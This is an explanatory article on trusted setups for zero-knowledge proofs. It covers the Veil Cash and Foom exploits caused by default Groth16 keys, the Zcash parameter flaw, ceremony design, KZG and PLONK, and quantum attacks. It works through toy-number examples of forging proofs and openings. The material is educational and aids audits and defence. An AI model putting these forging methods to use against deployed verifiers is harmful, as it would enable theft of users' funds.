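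Veil Cash is a privacy pool on Base, a network connected to Ethereum. Users deposit a fixed amount of ether (ETH) and later withdraw it to another address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Each withdrawal publishes a nullifier, a one-time code that stops anyone from withdrawing the same deposit twice. Foom was a lottery on Base and Ethereum that paid out in a similar way.

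Both teams had used snarkjs, a common toolkit for Groth16. When snarkjs creates a circuit's keys, it sets γ and δ to a placeholder value of 1, which appears in the keys as the fixed public point of the second group. Each contribution to the second phase then multiplies δ by a fresh random number. According to zkSecurity, neither team had made any contributions, so the placeholder went into the contracts that guarded the money.

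With γ = δ = 1, the check becomes A·B = α·β + D + C. The attacker copies α and β from the verification key to use as A and B, then sets C = −D. For the false weight 7, C = −79, which is 22 modulo 101. The right side is then 12 + 79 + 22 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101 and matches A·B. zkSecurity reproduced the problem with a toy circuit in which the prover claims to know two factors of a number. Its script forged a proof for 999 without using any factors, and snarkjs accepted it.

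The attacker drained one of Veil Cash's pools in a single transaction on about February 20. A contract called the withdrawal function 29 times, each with an invented nullifier and a new C, and took 0.1 ETH per call. DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto services, values the 2.9 ETH at about $5,700. Rekt's *Default Settings* recounts that the security firm Decurity then used the same flaw to move another 2.025 ETH from Veil Cash's remaining pools to safety and returned it. The attacker later returned the 2.9 ETH without explanation. zkSecurity's summary puts the loss at 5 ETH, while its detailed account gives 2.9 ETH. The larger figure probably combines the drained and rescued sums, which total 4.925 ETH.

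An audit firm had reviewed Veil Cash, but Rekt notes that the verifier contract was out of scope. zkSecurity admitted that the same could have happened to one of its own clients, because auditors often never see the deployment. It now intends to insist on reviewing it.

Foom's contracts on Base and Ethereum were emptied on February 26, after a detailed explanation of the Veil Cash attack had appeared online. A zkSecurity employee known as duha emptied the Base contract, and Decurity independently emptied the Ethereum one before a thief could. Ten forged withdrawals took 99.97% of the tokens on Base, and 30 took 99.99% on Ethereum.

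The two rescuers got different deals. Foom had earlier publicly challenged anyone to take about $500,000 in tokens on Base using code, and stated that the only rule was code. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* reports that the team nevertheless asked duha for 90% back, then gave in after a public argument. Decurity returned the Ethereum funds within hours and received a $100,000 fee.

The sources disagree on how much money was involved.

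| Source | Foom total |
|---|---|
| zkSecurity | about $1.5 million in its summary, about $1.4 million further down |
| QuillAudits | about $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base |
| Rekt | $2.26 million |

Rekt's total includes the $1.84 million that Decurity returned, Decurity's fee, and the $320,000 that duha kept, which another account puts at $330,000. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) describes only a theft, with the proceeds still in the attacker's accounts, probably because its analysis predates the news of the rescue. The sources agree much more closely on the number of tokens. Rekt counts 24.3 trillion across the two networks, and zkSecurity's figures give the same total when converted into whole tokens. The dollar totals therefore differ mostly because the sources used different prices for a thinly traded token.

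After the attacks, zkSecurity asked the security firm Dedaub to scan many blockchains for contracts that store the same point twice. Dedaub found a few Groth16 verifiers with γ equal to δ, but none held much money or had much recent activity. Some public code repositories also contained the pattern, including a teaching copy of the mixer Tornado Cash that 248 people had bookmarked.

Comparing two points in a key is easy, and every verifier should do it, but the test detects only a δ left at its default value. If a lone contributor had randomized δ and kept a copy, the two points would have differed and the contract would have passed the scan, yet the contributor could have emptied it at any time.

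### Zcash: too much in the published parameters

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment, launched in 2016 with an older proof system than Groth16. Its proofs guarantee that hidden payments don't create money. For about two years, anyone with the right file could have forged these proofs, even if every participant in the setup had destroyed their secrets.

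The cause was an error in the 2014 paper that described the proof system. Electric Coin Company (2019), the developer of Zcash, explains that the paper's setup algorithm output some elements that an honest prover never uses. A cheating prover could use them to bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of another.

A similar mistake in Groth16 would be to publish a point for K₄/δ, which belongs to the public value w′. In the one-weight example, this point would hide −4/7, which is 86. A developer could then take the honest proof for w′ = 1, with A = 1, B = 3 and C = 85, and subtract the extra point from C six times. The new C is 85 − 6·86 = −431, which reduces to 74, and the verifier accepts the proof for w′ = 7 even though the developer knows no secret.

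The software's file format left the extra elements out of the parameter files that Zcash users downloaded. But the elements were in the transcript, a large public record of the setup that the company had posted so others could check it.

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, found the error on March 1, 2018. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reports that Gabizon was tidying up slides for a talk on the setup procedure at a conference in Curaçao the next day. Many specialists had missed the error, including one who found a different mistake in the same paper in 2015. The 2014 design had no security proof of its own and relied on its similarity to an earlier scheme that had one. The company's researchers had since tried to write a proof, but they didn't find the error while doing so.

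Gabizon told a colleague, Sean Bowe, and the two told the chief executive and the chief technology officer. The four kept the flaw secret for eight months. They took the transcript offline and said it had been accidentally deleted. Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade with new parameters, which would have fixed the flaw sooner but could have alerted attackers. The group instead chose Bowe's proposal to hide the fix in Sapling, an upgrade already due to move Zcash to Groth16 with parameters from a new ceremony. Sapling went live on October 28, 2018. In November the company warned two other projects that used the same code, without giving them the details, and it published the full story on February 5, 2019.

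Electric Coin Company believes that nobody exploited the flaw. It argues that finding the error took rare expertise and that few people had downloaded the transcript. It also searched the blockchain for one kind of trace that an attack might have left, and found none.

The company's best hard evidence is a running total of how much the hidden pool should contain, which it can calculate because transfers in and out are public. If more money ever leaves than entered, someone has counterfeited coins. This has not happened, but the test is weak. Suppose users put 1,000 coins into the pool and a counterfeiter creates 300 more and withdraws them. The total falls to 700, which looks normal, and the fraud is exposed only if the honest owners try to take out more than 700. The proofs hide what an investigator would need to see inside the pool, so the company can only say that it has found no evidence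 of counterfeiting. zkSecurity wrote in 2026 that nobody knows whether anyone used the flaw.

This uncertainty comes from zero knowledge and would remain without a trusted setup. Zcash's newest pool, Orchard, has no trusted setup, but in 2026 the security engineer Taylor Hornby found a flaw in it that also allowed unlimited counterfeiting. Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026) reports that the Orchard circuit lacked a constraint, so a prover could feed false inputs into one of its calculations. The flaw had been there since the pool opened in May 2022. Hornby found it with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and wrote a working exploit in a test environment. Shielded Labs, which had hired Hornby, has seen no sign that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, but says there is no clear cryptographic way to find out.

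## Setup ceremonies with many contributors

Someone who runs a Groth16 setup alone learns every secret needed to forge proofs, and others have to trust that person to destroy those secrets. In a ceremony, many contributors each mix a fresh secret into the parameters, and nobody can work out the combined secret if at least one contributor destroys their share. Veil Cash and Foom lost their funds because nobody had contributed to the second phase of their setups.

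### One contribution, step by step

The circuit for the one-weight model needs points that hide τ and τ². A ceremony begins with τ = 1, so both points start as the public point G. Alice, the first contributor, picks 5 at random, multiplies one point by 5 and the other by 5² = 25, and publishes [5] and [25].

Bob downloads these points and picks 2. He multiplies [5] by 2 to get [10], and [25] by 2² = 4 to get [100]. The string now hides τ = 10, but Bob doesn't know this value because he never saw Alice's 5. In a longer string he would multiply the point for τ³ by 8, the next by 16, and so on. He updates α and β the same way, using two more secrets. If α is 3 and he picks 6 for it, he multiplies the point for α·τ = 15 by 6 · 2 = 12. This gives the point for 180, or 79 modulo 101, which is the new α times the new τ, 18 · 10. Then he destroys his secrets.

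Recovering τ = 10 requires both Alice's 5 and Bob's 2. If Alice has erased her number and Bob keeps his, he knows only that τ is twice some number he can't find. The same holds if Alice keeps hers and Bob erases his, so the order of contributions doesn't matter. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau add in *SoK*, a survey of ceremonies, that an honest contributor's protection continues after the ceremony. A thief who breaks into Alice's computer a year later can't recover her number because she has already erased it.

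### Catching a bad contribution

Along with the new string, Bob publishes [2] in both groups and a proof that he knows the 2. In the version that Kohlweiss and colleagues use, he hashes these two points to a curve point R, which hides a number r that nobody knows. He then multiplies R by 2 and publishes the result. If r is 30, the result hides 60, and anyone can use a pairing to check that 60 = 30 · 2. Someone who had the points for 2 but not the number would have to multiply two hidden numbers, which nobody knows how to do.

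Two further tests check the string. One links it to Alice's:

e([10]₁, H) = e([5]₁, [2]₂), because 10 = 5 · 2

The other checks that the points hide consecutive powers of one number:

e([100]₁, H) = e([10]₁, [10]₂), because 100 = 10 · 10

If Bob had multiplied [25] by 2 instead of 4, the last point would hide 50 and the second test would fail. In a longer string, verifiers test each power against the one before it. They also reject a string that hides τ = 0. Bob could produce one by choosing 0 as his secret, which would erase Alice's contribution and leave a τ that everybody knows.

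Bob could cheat more cleverly by discarding Alice's points and publishing [3] and [9], made from a τ he knows. These points pass the test for consecutive powers, but to pass the link test Bob also needs the number that turns 5 into 3. That number is 41, since 5 · 41 = 205, which is 3 modulo 101. To find it, Bob would have to divide by Alice's secret, which he doesn't know.

A coordinator normally passes the files from one contributor to the next. Bingol notes in *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters* that contributors don't have to trust the coordinator's arithmetic, because the coordinator uses no secrets and anyone can repeat the calculations. But the coordinator can refuse contributors, and Wang and colleagues found no ceremony that had run without a coordinator.

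Anyone who distrusts all the other contributors can join the ceremony. Kohlweiss and colleagues point out that such a person only has to check the chain from their own contribution onward. A regulator who contributed honestly could ignore all earlier contributions, even if every earlier contributor was dishonest.

### Why each phase needs an honest contributor

The first phase randomizes τ, α and β, and the second randomizes δ for one circuit. The first phase has to end before the coordinator derives the circuit-specific points, because changing τ later would make those points useless.

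Suppose the first phase had stopped at τ = 5, α = 3 and β = 4. Carol opens the second phase with δ = 7, which turns the hidden 13 and 12 into 74 and 45 as before. Dan picks 2, so δ becomes 14 and the two numbers become 37 and 73. The pairing test on the key still works, because 37 · 14 = 518 leaves a remainder of 13 and 73 · 14 = 1022 leaves a remainder of 12.

Since either τ or δ is enough to forge proofs, each phase needs its own honest contributor. If Alice and Bob both keep their numbers, they can forge proofs no matter how carefully Carol and Dan behave. The phases often have different contributors, and a project that advertises the number of people in its second phase may have had far fewer in its first.

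### Security proofs with and without a random beacon

The last contributor has seen everyone else's points and can try one secret after another until the final string has some chosen feature. Getting a point whose encoding starts with twenty zero bits, for example, takes about a million attempts. This doesn't reveal τ, but it means τ is no longer perfectly random, and the usual security proofs for Groth16 assume that it is.

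The protocol behind Zcash's first parameters dealt with this by making everyone commit to their secrets before the first contribution. The organizers therefore had to choose the participants in advance, and each participant had to guard their secrets until the end. If anyone dropped out, the protocol could not finish. Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* acknowledges that the earlier protocol could not scale beyond a handful of people.

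In 2017, Bowe and colleagues removed the commitments and ended each phase with a random beacon, a public random value that nobody can know before a set time. The coordinator mixes it in like one more contribution. *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) describes the beacon for Zcash's Sapling ceremony. The organizers picked a future Bitcoin block and, starting from its hash, applied the SHA-256 hash function 2⁴² times (about four trillion). Repeated hashing is slow and extra computers don't speed it up, so a miner could not learn the result in time to decide whether to discard the block.

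The security proof by Bowe and colleagues holds even if an attacker has limited influence on the beacon. It relies on the generic group model, which assumes that attackers can't exploit any special feature of the curve.

The beacon removes bias but adds no secrecy. If all the contributors pool their secrets, they can multiply in the published beacon value and obtain τ. Bottinelli, who audited ceremony software for the security firm NCC Group, presents the beacon as the remedy in a simplified ceremony where Bob discards Alice's contribution, but it wouldn't help there because Bob would know both his own number and the beacon's. The link test and the proof of knowledge stop Bob from discarding Alice's contribution.

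Good beacons are also hard to find. Kohlweiss and colleagues note that miners can bias a beacon made from blockchain blocks, and that better designs need special hardware or their own setup ceremony. Their 2021 proof needs no beacon because it shows that the last contributor's bias on the string doesn't help a forger. According to their theorem, if the string passes verification and each phase had at least one honest contributor, an attacker who gets a proof accepted must know a valid witness. This holds even if the attacker contributes as often as they like and sees every intermediate string.

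The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first is the algebraic group model, in which an attacker can make new points only by combining points it has already seen. The second is that the hash function behaves like a random one. The third is that nobody can find a secret number from curve points that hide its powers. Because of the division by δ, this must hold even if the attacker is also given a point that hides the inverse of a known combination of the secret. Kohlweiss and colleagues prove that this third assumption is almost equivalent to the standard one without the extra point.

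Bowe and colleagues had shown that a contributor must know their secret, but not when the attacker also sees other people's proofs and the points of the string. The 2021 paper proves this stronger property for a slightly simplified version. It also covers ceremonies that had a beacon, by treating the beacon as one more dishonest contributor. But it models a ceremony for a single circuit, whereas many projects run separate second phases on top of one shared first phase.

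### From six contributors to 141,416

Wang and colleagues collected the size of each ceremony and what it cost a contributor to take part.

| Ceremony | Contributions | Data | Time for each contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash, 2016 | 6 | 7 GB | about 2 days |
| Zcash Sapling, first phase | 87 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Zcash Sapling, second phase | 91 | 741 MB | 40 minutes |
| Ethereum KZG, 2023 | 141,416 | 7.2 MB | 3 minutes |
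| RISC Zero, second phase | 238 | 3.5 GB | 25 minutes |

Zcash's first ceremony had few participants and made up for this with elaborate precautions. The participants included academics, a Zcash founder, the whistleblower Edward Snowden and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who openly criticized the project. Todd recounts that each of them bought a new computer with cash from a randomly chosen shop, so that nobody could tamper with it beforehand. These computers were never connected to a network, and participants carried data to and from them on DVDs. They destroyed the computers afterwards, according to Wang and colleagues. These precautions could not protect against the flaw that later threatened Zcash, because it was in the published formula.

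Ethereum's ceremony produced strings for KZG commitments, the polynomial commitments that the network uses to handle large amounts of data. The strings depend only on τ, not on any particular circuit, so a single phase was enough. They were short, and most people contributed through a web page. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) reports that the ceremony ran for 208 days. Contributors had to sign in with a GitHub account or an Ethereum address. To keep out spam, the organizers required the address to have a minimum number of past transactions, which they varied between 3 and 128.

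The ceremony received 141,416 contributions. PSE's *Retrospective* (2025), by the Ethereum Foundation team that helped run the ceremony, gives this as the number of contributors, but the Foundation found that many contributions came from linked addresses controlled by one person. Extra contributions can't weaken the string, so the Foundation considers this harmless, but they add little protection if one person made them all. Nobody knows how many separate people took part.

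The company RISC Zero makes a proof system for ordinary programs. Its main proofs are transparent but long, so it wraps them in Groth16. The wrapper's circuit checks that a long proof is valid, and this one circuit needed a ceremony. Campos-Araoz and Zerrell report 238 contributions to it in *Verifying RISC Zero’s Trusted Setup Ceremony*.

The contributors to RISC Zero's own ceremony randomized only δ. For τ, α and β, RISC Zero used a file from Perpetual Powers of Tau, a shared first phase that has been open since 2019. PSE counted 85 contributors to it by January 2025, but Wang and colleagues list RISC Zero's file as including only the first 54. Taking part in the shared phase is harder than in RISC Zero's ceremony, because each contributor has to process about 100 GB on a rented server. A forger would need all the secrets from either group, and the group of 54 is smaller.

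The difference between the phases can distort ratings. *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog*, a proposal from L2BEAT, which monitors Ethereum projects, requires at least 150 contributions for its top rating and at least 30 for its middle one. L2BEAT admits that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. It gave RISC Zero the top rating and Polygon zkEVM the middle one because Polygon's string had 55 contributions. But that string also comes from Perpetual Powers of Tau, and RISC Zero's first phase had about as many contributions.

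### Checking the circuit and the key

RISC Zero's *Trusted Setup Security* sets out four steps for checking its ceremony. They follow a list by the cryptographer Kobi Gurkan of ways a project could stage a ceremony and secretly keep a backdoor.

The first step is to confirm that the circuit is the intended one and has no flaws, because a flawed circuit can accept false claims even if the ceremony was perfect. For example, if someone left the second constraint out of the one-weight circuit, nothing would tie the new weight to the training step. The developer could then produce a valid proof for any weight by following the normal procedure, without any contributor's secret leaking. RISC Zero publishes its circuit's source code along with outside audits. Reading the code takes expertise, and audits can miss flaws, as they did with Zcash.

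The second step is mechanical. A verifier compiles the source code into a list of constraints and compares its hash with the one RISC Zero published. The verifier then runs snarkjs, the toolkit that Veil Cash and Foom used, on the constraints, the first-phase file and the final key. The program checks the chain of contributions and tests the key's points against the circuit. If both checks pass, it prints the contributions and a message that the key is fine. Comparing hashes shows only that the verifier and RISC Zero have the same circuit, so this step can't replace the first.

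This step also catches organizers who hold a genuine ceremony and then publish a different key. In the example, the ceremony ended with δ = 14 and a point that hides 37. Dishonest organizers could pick δ = 9 themselves and publish a key with a point that hides 13/9 = 80. The key is consistent, because 80 · 9 = 720, which is 13 modulo 101, so a verifier who tests only the key would accept it. A verifier who also compares the key's [δ] with the one in the last contribution would detect the fraud, since 9 is not 14.

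The comparison has to include the key in use. Citrea's *Trusted Setup Verification* explains how to check the setup behind a bridge that moves bitcoin to another network. Citrea adapted RISC Zero's circuit, so it had to run its own second phase. The listed steps end when snarkjs verifies the final key file, so a verifier still has to compare that file with the key in the bridge's software. The files are more than 10 GB, and the calculation needs more than 32 GB of memory and takes from half an hour to several hours. A regulator could easily do this, but few ordinary users will bother.

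All this depends on continued access to the transcript, the public record of every contribution. Wang and colleagues mark about two in five of the ceremonies in their table as no longer having complete public transcripts. Some of these transcripts may still be available but poorly indexed, because people who replied to L2BEAT's proposal supplied links to Celo and Aleo transcripts that L2BEAT or the survey had listed as unavailable.

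### Contributors who are not independent

In the third step, a verifier checks who the contributors were. Each of RISC Zero's contributors let the ceremony software post a hash of their contribution to their own GitHub account. The verifier compares these posts with the transcript to check that the organizers didn't invent contributions in other people's names. Contributors can later edit or delete their posts, and RISC Zero tells verifiers not to count a missing post as evidence of security, even though the contributor may only have been clearing out old files.

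The posts can't show that the accounts belong to different people, or that those people would refuse to collude. One person can open many accounts, as Ethereum's ceremony demonstrated. L2BEAT's more modest reason for asking projects to publish contributors' identities is that otherwise nobody could notice if the organizers had made every contribution themselves.

SP1, a competitor of RISC Zero's system, shows that naming contributors publicly doesn't solve the problem either. Succinct's *Security Model*, the documentation for version 4.0.0 of SP1, names the seven people who contributed to its Groth16 setup. All seven were contributors to the project, and L2BEAT's *SP1* notes that there was no public call to join. Nothing suggests that they kept their secrets instead of deleting them. But one employer could have asked all seven to do so, and one break-in at the company might have exposed all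 the secrets. Succinct tells users who are uneasy about this to choose its other wrapper, which relies on a public ceremony with 176 participants and takes three to four times as long to produce a proof.

Independence among contributors matters more than their number. Suppose each contributor has a 90% chance of failing, through dishonesty or a break-in, and the failures are independent. The chance that everyone fails is 53% in a ceremony with six people and about 1 in 78 billion in one with 238. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single event exposes everyone's secret, the risk of compromise is at least 1%, however many people contribute.

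### Shared software and weak randomness

Software is the most likely source of such an event. An honest participant can follow every instruction and still run a program that leaks the secret. Todd complained that all six participants in Zcash's first ceremony ran identical software, and that he knew of no independent audit of how the organizers had turned the source code into the discs. He argued that this made the ceremony meaningless until someone did the audit, and he later withdrew his account because his questions about the discs had not been answered. Wang and colleagues note that NCC Group audited the source code, but that is a separate step from building the discs.

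Software can leave a copy of a contributor's secret behind without being malicious. Bottinelli explains that a number usually stays in the computer's memory after a program finishes with it. A programmer can add an instruction to overwrite the number, but the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, may remove that instruction because the program never uses the number again. The contributor then wrongly believes that the secret is gone.

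Weak random numbers are worse, because an attacker doesn't need access to anybody's computer. If a bug limits everyone's secret to a trillion possible values, an attacker could compute the point for each value and compare it with the points that contributors published next to their proofs of knowledge. Each match reveals one contributor's secret. One pass through the trillion values finds them all, so a ceremony with 238 contributors is hardly safer than a ceremony with one.

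RISC Zero's fourth step is to look for security holes in the ceremony itself. RISC Zero ran the ceremony with PSE's help, using p0tion, an open-source tool that PSE maintains. This limited RISC Zero's ability to manipulate the software, but it doesn't protect against a bug in p0tion. PSE reports that more than 15 ceremonies have used the tool, so a serious bug could affect several systems at once.

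The remedy is for contributors to use different programs and different sources of randomness. Wang and colleagues cite Ethereum's ceremony as a model and count ten independent implementations. The Ethereum Foundation's list has ten entries, but two are versions of the same web page, and at least three of the others use the same library for curve arithmetic. The Foundation also set aside two weeks for 14 special contributions. One team computed its contribution aboard a satellite, another took its random numbers from a chemical explosion, and others used a marble machine or the noise of Sydney. A flaw in the standard web page would probably not have affected these contributions, and one sound contribution is enough to secure the setup.

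### Deletion

None of the four steps shows that anyone destroyed their secret. Copying digital data leaves no trace, so a contributor who erases their secret in front of witnesses may have already saved a copy. Wang and colleagues mention proposals for proving deletion with quantum computers, but these remain theoretical. They also consider secure hardware, chips meant to hide data from their owners, and note that researchers have repeatedly broken such chips.

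Videos, smashed laptops and participants with reputations to lose make it less plausible that all the contributors are lying, and the Ethereum Foundation argues that contributions from large groups are harder to fake. Todd, however, told readers that he and the other five participants could never prove to an outsider that they hadn't colluded, and that anyone who didn't trust him should stop reading. Even a contributor who is certain they erased the number has to trust the computer that generated it.

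## Reference strings shared by many programs

A developer that changes its training recipe must run a new second phase before using Groth16 again, and a company that trains many models would soon have many ceremonies to organize and defend. Other proof systems use one reference string for all circuits up to a size limit. The best known of these rely on a polynomial commitment with a single setup secret.

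### The KZG commitment

A polynomial commitment is a short value that fixes a polynomial and lets the committer prove the polynomial's value at a chosen point. *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, 2010) introduced the idea and the construction now called KZG. The KZG reference string consists of the powers of τ in the first group (G, [τ], [τ²], …, [τⁿ]), plus H and [τ]₂ in the second.

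The owner commits to a polynomial f by multiplying the published points by f's coefficients and adding the results, which gives [f(τ)]. For example, if f(X) = 3 + X and τ = 5, again modulo 101, then adding three copies of G to the point [5] gives the commitment [8]. The commitment is a single point even for a polynomial with a billion coefficients.

Suppose a verifier asks for the value at 2, which is f(2) = 5. The proof relies on a fact from school algebra: f(X) − v is a multiple of X − 2 exactly when f(2) = v. Here f(X) − 5 = X − 2, so the quotient is 1, and the proof is the quotient's hidden value at τ, which is [1]. The verifier tests

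e([8]₁ − [5]₁, H) = e([1]₁, [τ]₂ − [2]₂)

The left side encodes 8 − 5 = 3 and the right side encodes 1 · (5 − 2) = 3, so the verifier accepts.

Now the owner wants to claim that the value at 2 is 20. The difference f(X) − 20 is not a multiple of X − 2, so no quotient polynomial exists. But the verifier tests only one number, and someone who knows τ can solve for it:

proof = (8 − 20) / (5 − 2) = −12/3 = −4 = 97

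Modulo 101, the left side of the check is 8 − 20 = −12 ≡ 89, and the right side is 97 · 3 = 291 ≡ 89. The two sides match, so the verifier accepts 20 for a commitment already opened to 5.

The forged proof is also an honest proof for a different polynomial, 28 − 4X, which equals 8 at X = 5 and so has the same commitment as 3 + X. Its value at 2 is 20. A huge number of polynomials share each commitment, and the commitment is binding only because nobody who lacks τ can find two of them.

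Kate and colleagues proved this on the assumption that, given the string, nobody can choose a number c and produce the point [1/(τ + c)]. Anyone who opened one commitment to two values could produce such a point. In the example, the two proofs differ by 1 − 97 = 5 and the two values by 20 − 5 = 15. Dividing gives 5/15 = 1/3 = 34, which is 1/(τ − 2). The forger can do the same division with the hidden proofs because they know both claimed values.

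### How PLONK turns a circuit into commitments

The KZG string depends on τ and on nothing else, so the circuit has to enter the proof some other way. Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019), in *PLONK*, designed the system that is now the usual example. (Gabizon is the cryptographer who had found the Zcash error the year before.) PLONK writes a program as a list of gates, each with a left input, a right input and an output. The one-weight training step takes four gates:

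| Gate | Left | Right | Output | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 2 | w = 3 | prediction = 6 | multiply |
| 2 | prediction = 6 | y = 5 | error = 1 | subtract |
| 3 | error = 1 | x = 2 | gradient = 2 | multiply |
| 4 | w = 3 | gradient = 2 | w′ = 1 | subtract |

Groth16 needed two constraints for the same step because its constraints can include additions and subtractions in their sums, whereas a basic PLONK circuit uses gates for them.

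Every gate obeys one formula, in which L, R and O are the left, right and output values:

q₁·L + q₂·R + q₃·O + q₄·L·R + q₅ = 0

The five coefficients determine what the gate does. A multiplication gate has q₄ = 1 and q₃ = −1, a subtraction gate has q₁ = 1, q₂ = −1 and q₃ = −1, and the other coefficients in each are zero. PLONK turns each column of coefficients into a polynomial, as Groth16 does with its constraints. The commitments to these polynomials go into the verification key, and anyone can compute them from the universal string without knowing a secret.

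The formula alone does not connect the gates. A developer could use 6 as the output of gate 1 and 7 as the left input of gate 2, though both should equal the prediction. PLONK therefore numbers all twelve cells in the table and swaps the numbers of cells that must agree. Suppose the two prediction cells have the numbers 9 and 2. If both cells hold 6, the swap turns the pairs (6, 9) and (6, 2) into (6, 2) and (6, 9), which is the same set. If one holds 7 instead, the two sets differ. PLONK compares the sets by multiplying random combinations of the pairs in each, which almost always reveals a mismatch. The key also contains commitments to the swapped numbering.

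To make a proof, the developer commits to the columns L, R and O and to the quotient showing that the formula holds at every gate. The developer then hashes the commitments to get an unpredictable point z and opens the polynomials at z. The verifier checks the formula on the opened values. The commitments must come first, because a developer who knew z beforehand could pick polynomials that satisfy the formula only at z.

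A forger who knows τ can commit to anything, wait for z, and then open each commitment to whatever value the formula requires, as in the example where [8] opened to 20. This works even for the commitments in the verification key, so the forger can skip the circuit. Forging a proof therefore takes the same amount of work however long the training run is.

Marlin, from 2020, and the slightly older Sonic follow the same pattern of committing, hashing and opening. Marlin uses the same kind of constraints as Groth16 and commits to the tables of their coefficients. Sonic describes the circuit with a polynomial in two variables. Its soundness depends on a second secret number in addition to τ, the only number that PLONK's setup has to keep secret.

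### What universal and updatable mean

Groth and colleagues defined universal reference strings in 2018. A reference string is universal if it serves every circuit up to a fixed size and a public algorithm derives each circuit's keys from it. The derivation uses no secret, so anyone can repeat it and compare the results.

A reference string is updatable if anyone can take the current string, mix in fresh randomness, and publish the new string with a proof that the update was correct. Anyone can verify the chain of these proofs. Soundness must then hold as long as the creator of the first string or at least one updater was honest. For KZG, an update is the same calculation as a contribution to the first phase of a ceremony. A ceremony has to finish before anyone relies on its result, but an updatable string can take new contributions after years of use.

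The two properties are separate, and Groth16 has neither in full. Its circuit-specific points are fixed sums, and Groth and colleagues proved that such sums prevent updating. Suppose a string contains [s² + s] but neither [s²] nor [s]. An updater who doubles s must produce [4s² + 2s]. Anyone could then subtract twice the old point to get [2s²] and halve that to get [s²]. With s = 5, the points encode 30 and 110, and (110 − 60)/2 = 25. Anyone who can update the sum can therefore extract its separate terms, and Groth16 is sound only if the prover cannot do this. After the second phase, contributors can still refresh δ, but nobody can refresh τ.

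The reference string in the first universal and updatable design grew with the square of the circuit size, so a circuit with a million constraints would need on the order of a trillion points. *Sonic*, by Mary Maller and colleagues, reduced this to linear growth in 2019. Lu writes in *Concretely Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument System Based on Input Transformation and Direct Computation* that PLONK and Marlin then made proving much faster than Sonic. Lu, who is promoting a competing system, adds that universal systems still usually take more than 100 seconds on one processor thread for a circuit of about a million constraints.

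### One ceremony instead of many

A universal string most helps someone whose programs keep changing. If the developer in the example doubles the learning rate, q₄ in gate 3 changes from 1 to 2. Anyone can then compute the new verification key in the time it takes to add some curve points, without a new ceremony.

| | Groth16 | PLONK |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremonies | A first phase that many circuits can share, and a second phase for each circuit | One for all circuits up to the size limit |
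| Proof on BN254 | 3 points, 128 bytes | 9 points and 6 numbers, 480 bytes |
| Leak of τ | Every circuit built on that first phase | Every circuit that uses the string |
| Leak of δ | One circuit | No such secret |

Proof size matters on blockchains, where every byte and curve operation costs money, but it barely matters to a regulator, who can download 480 bytes as easily as 128. Kohlweiss and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the universal systems were still less efficient than Groth16, and mentioned Mirage, a modified Groth16 with a universal string, as another compromise.

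If the secret behind a universal string leaks, every program that uses the string is compromised. Groth16 projects that share a first phase, such as Perpetual Powers of Tau, take the same risk. To isolate its circuit from other people's leaks, a Groth16 project would have to run its own first phase, and few do. For most projects, then, the second phase only adds another step that can fail. Veil Cash and Foom skipped the second phase, a mistake they could not have made with PLONK, which doesn't have one. Succinct's other wrapper for SP1, which relies on a public ceremony, uses PLONK.

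A thief who steals δ for one small lottery can empty only that lottery. The secret behind a popular universal string would be worth far more, and if it leaked, all the string's users would have to switch to a new one at once. But a popular string also attracts more contributors and more people who check the transcript. Although neither effect has been measured reliably, one large ceremony that included outsiders seems safer than dozens of small ones among colleagues.

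### What an update repairs

Suppose a thief knows that τ = 5, and an honest person then updates the string with a secret factor of 2, making the new τ 10. The thief can't find 10, so the old secret is useless against anyone who has switched to the new string.

To switch, each verifier has to replace its verification key with one derived from the new string. A blockchain contract that nobody can modify will keep accepting forgeries under the old key, no matter how many people update the string.

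Old commitments don't carry over to the new string either. The commitment to 3 + X, for example, changes from [8] to [13]. Only the owner can make this change, because it requires the coefficients. The owner also can't convincingly prove that [13] and [8] contain the same polynomial, because the proof would have to open [8], which the thief can open to anything. A developer that committed to its weights with KZG would need other evidence of what it had committed to, such as a hash published at the same time.

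Updating the string also doesn't show whether proofs that verifiers accepted under the old string are genuine. Only one point satisfies the KZG check for a given claimed value, so a forged opening carries no trace of how someone calculated it. If the thief had τ in March and the update came in June, every proof first seen between March and June is suspect. Proofs from before March are safe if a reliable record shows when they appeared, but the date of a leak is usually unknown. An honest developer could prove its old claims again under the new string, but only if it had kept the training data and could reconstruct the intermediate values.

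### Recovering the secret with a quantum computer

The attacks described so far depend on dishonest or careless contributors. A large quantum computer would remove that requirement. The string contains [τ], and finding τ from [τ] and G is the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers can't solve at these sizes. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves it efficiently. The algorithm doesn't need anyone's individual share, so Ethereum's 141,416 contributions would not protect against it. If Alice contributed 5 and Bob contributed 2, for example, it would compute the number 10 directly from the point [10].

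*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an on-setup attack. Google Quantum AI first released the paper in March, with coauthors from the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford. It also describes two other kinds of attack. An on-spend attack must find the key to a payment before the network records the payment, which takes about ten minutes on Bitcoin. An at-rest attack targets a key that has been public for a long time, but each key needs a separate quantum computation. An on-setup attack needs one quantum computation in total, and the attacker can then use the resulting secret on ordinary computers, copy it and sell it.

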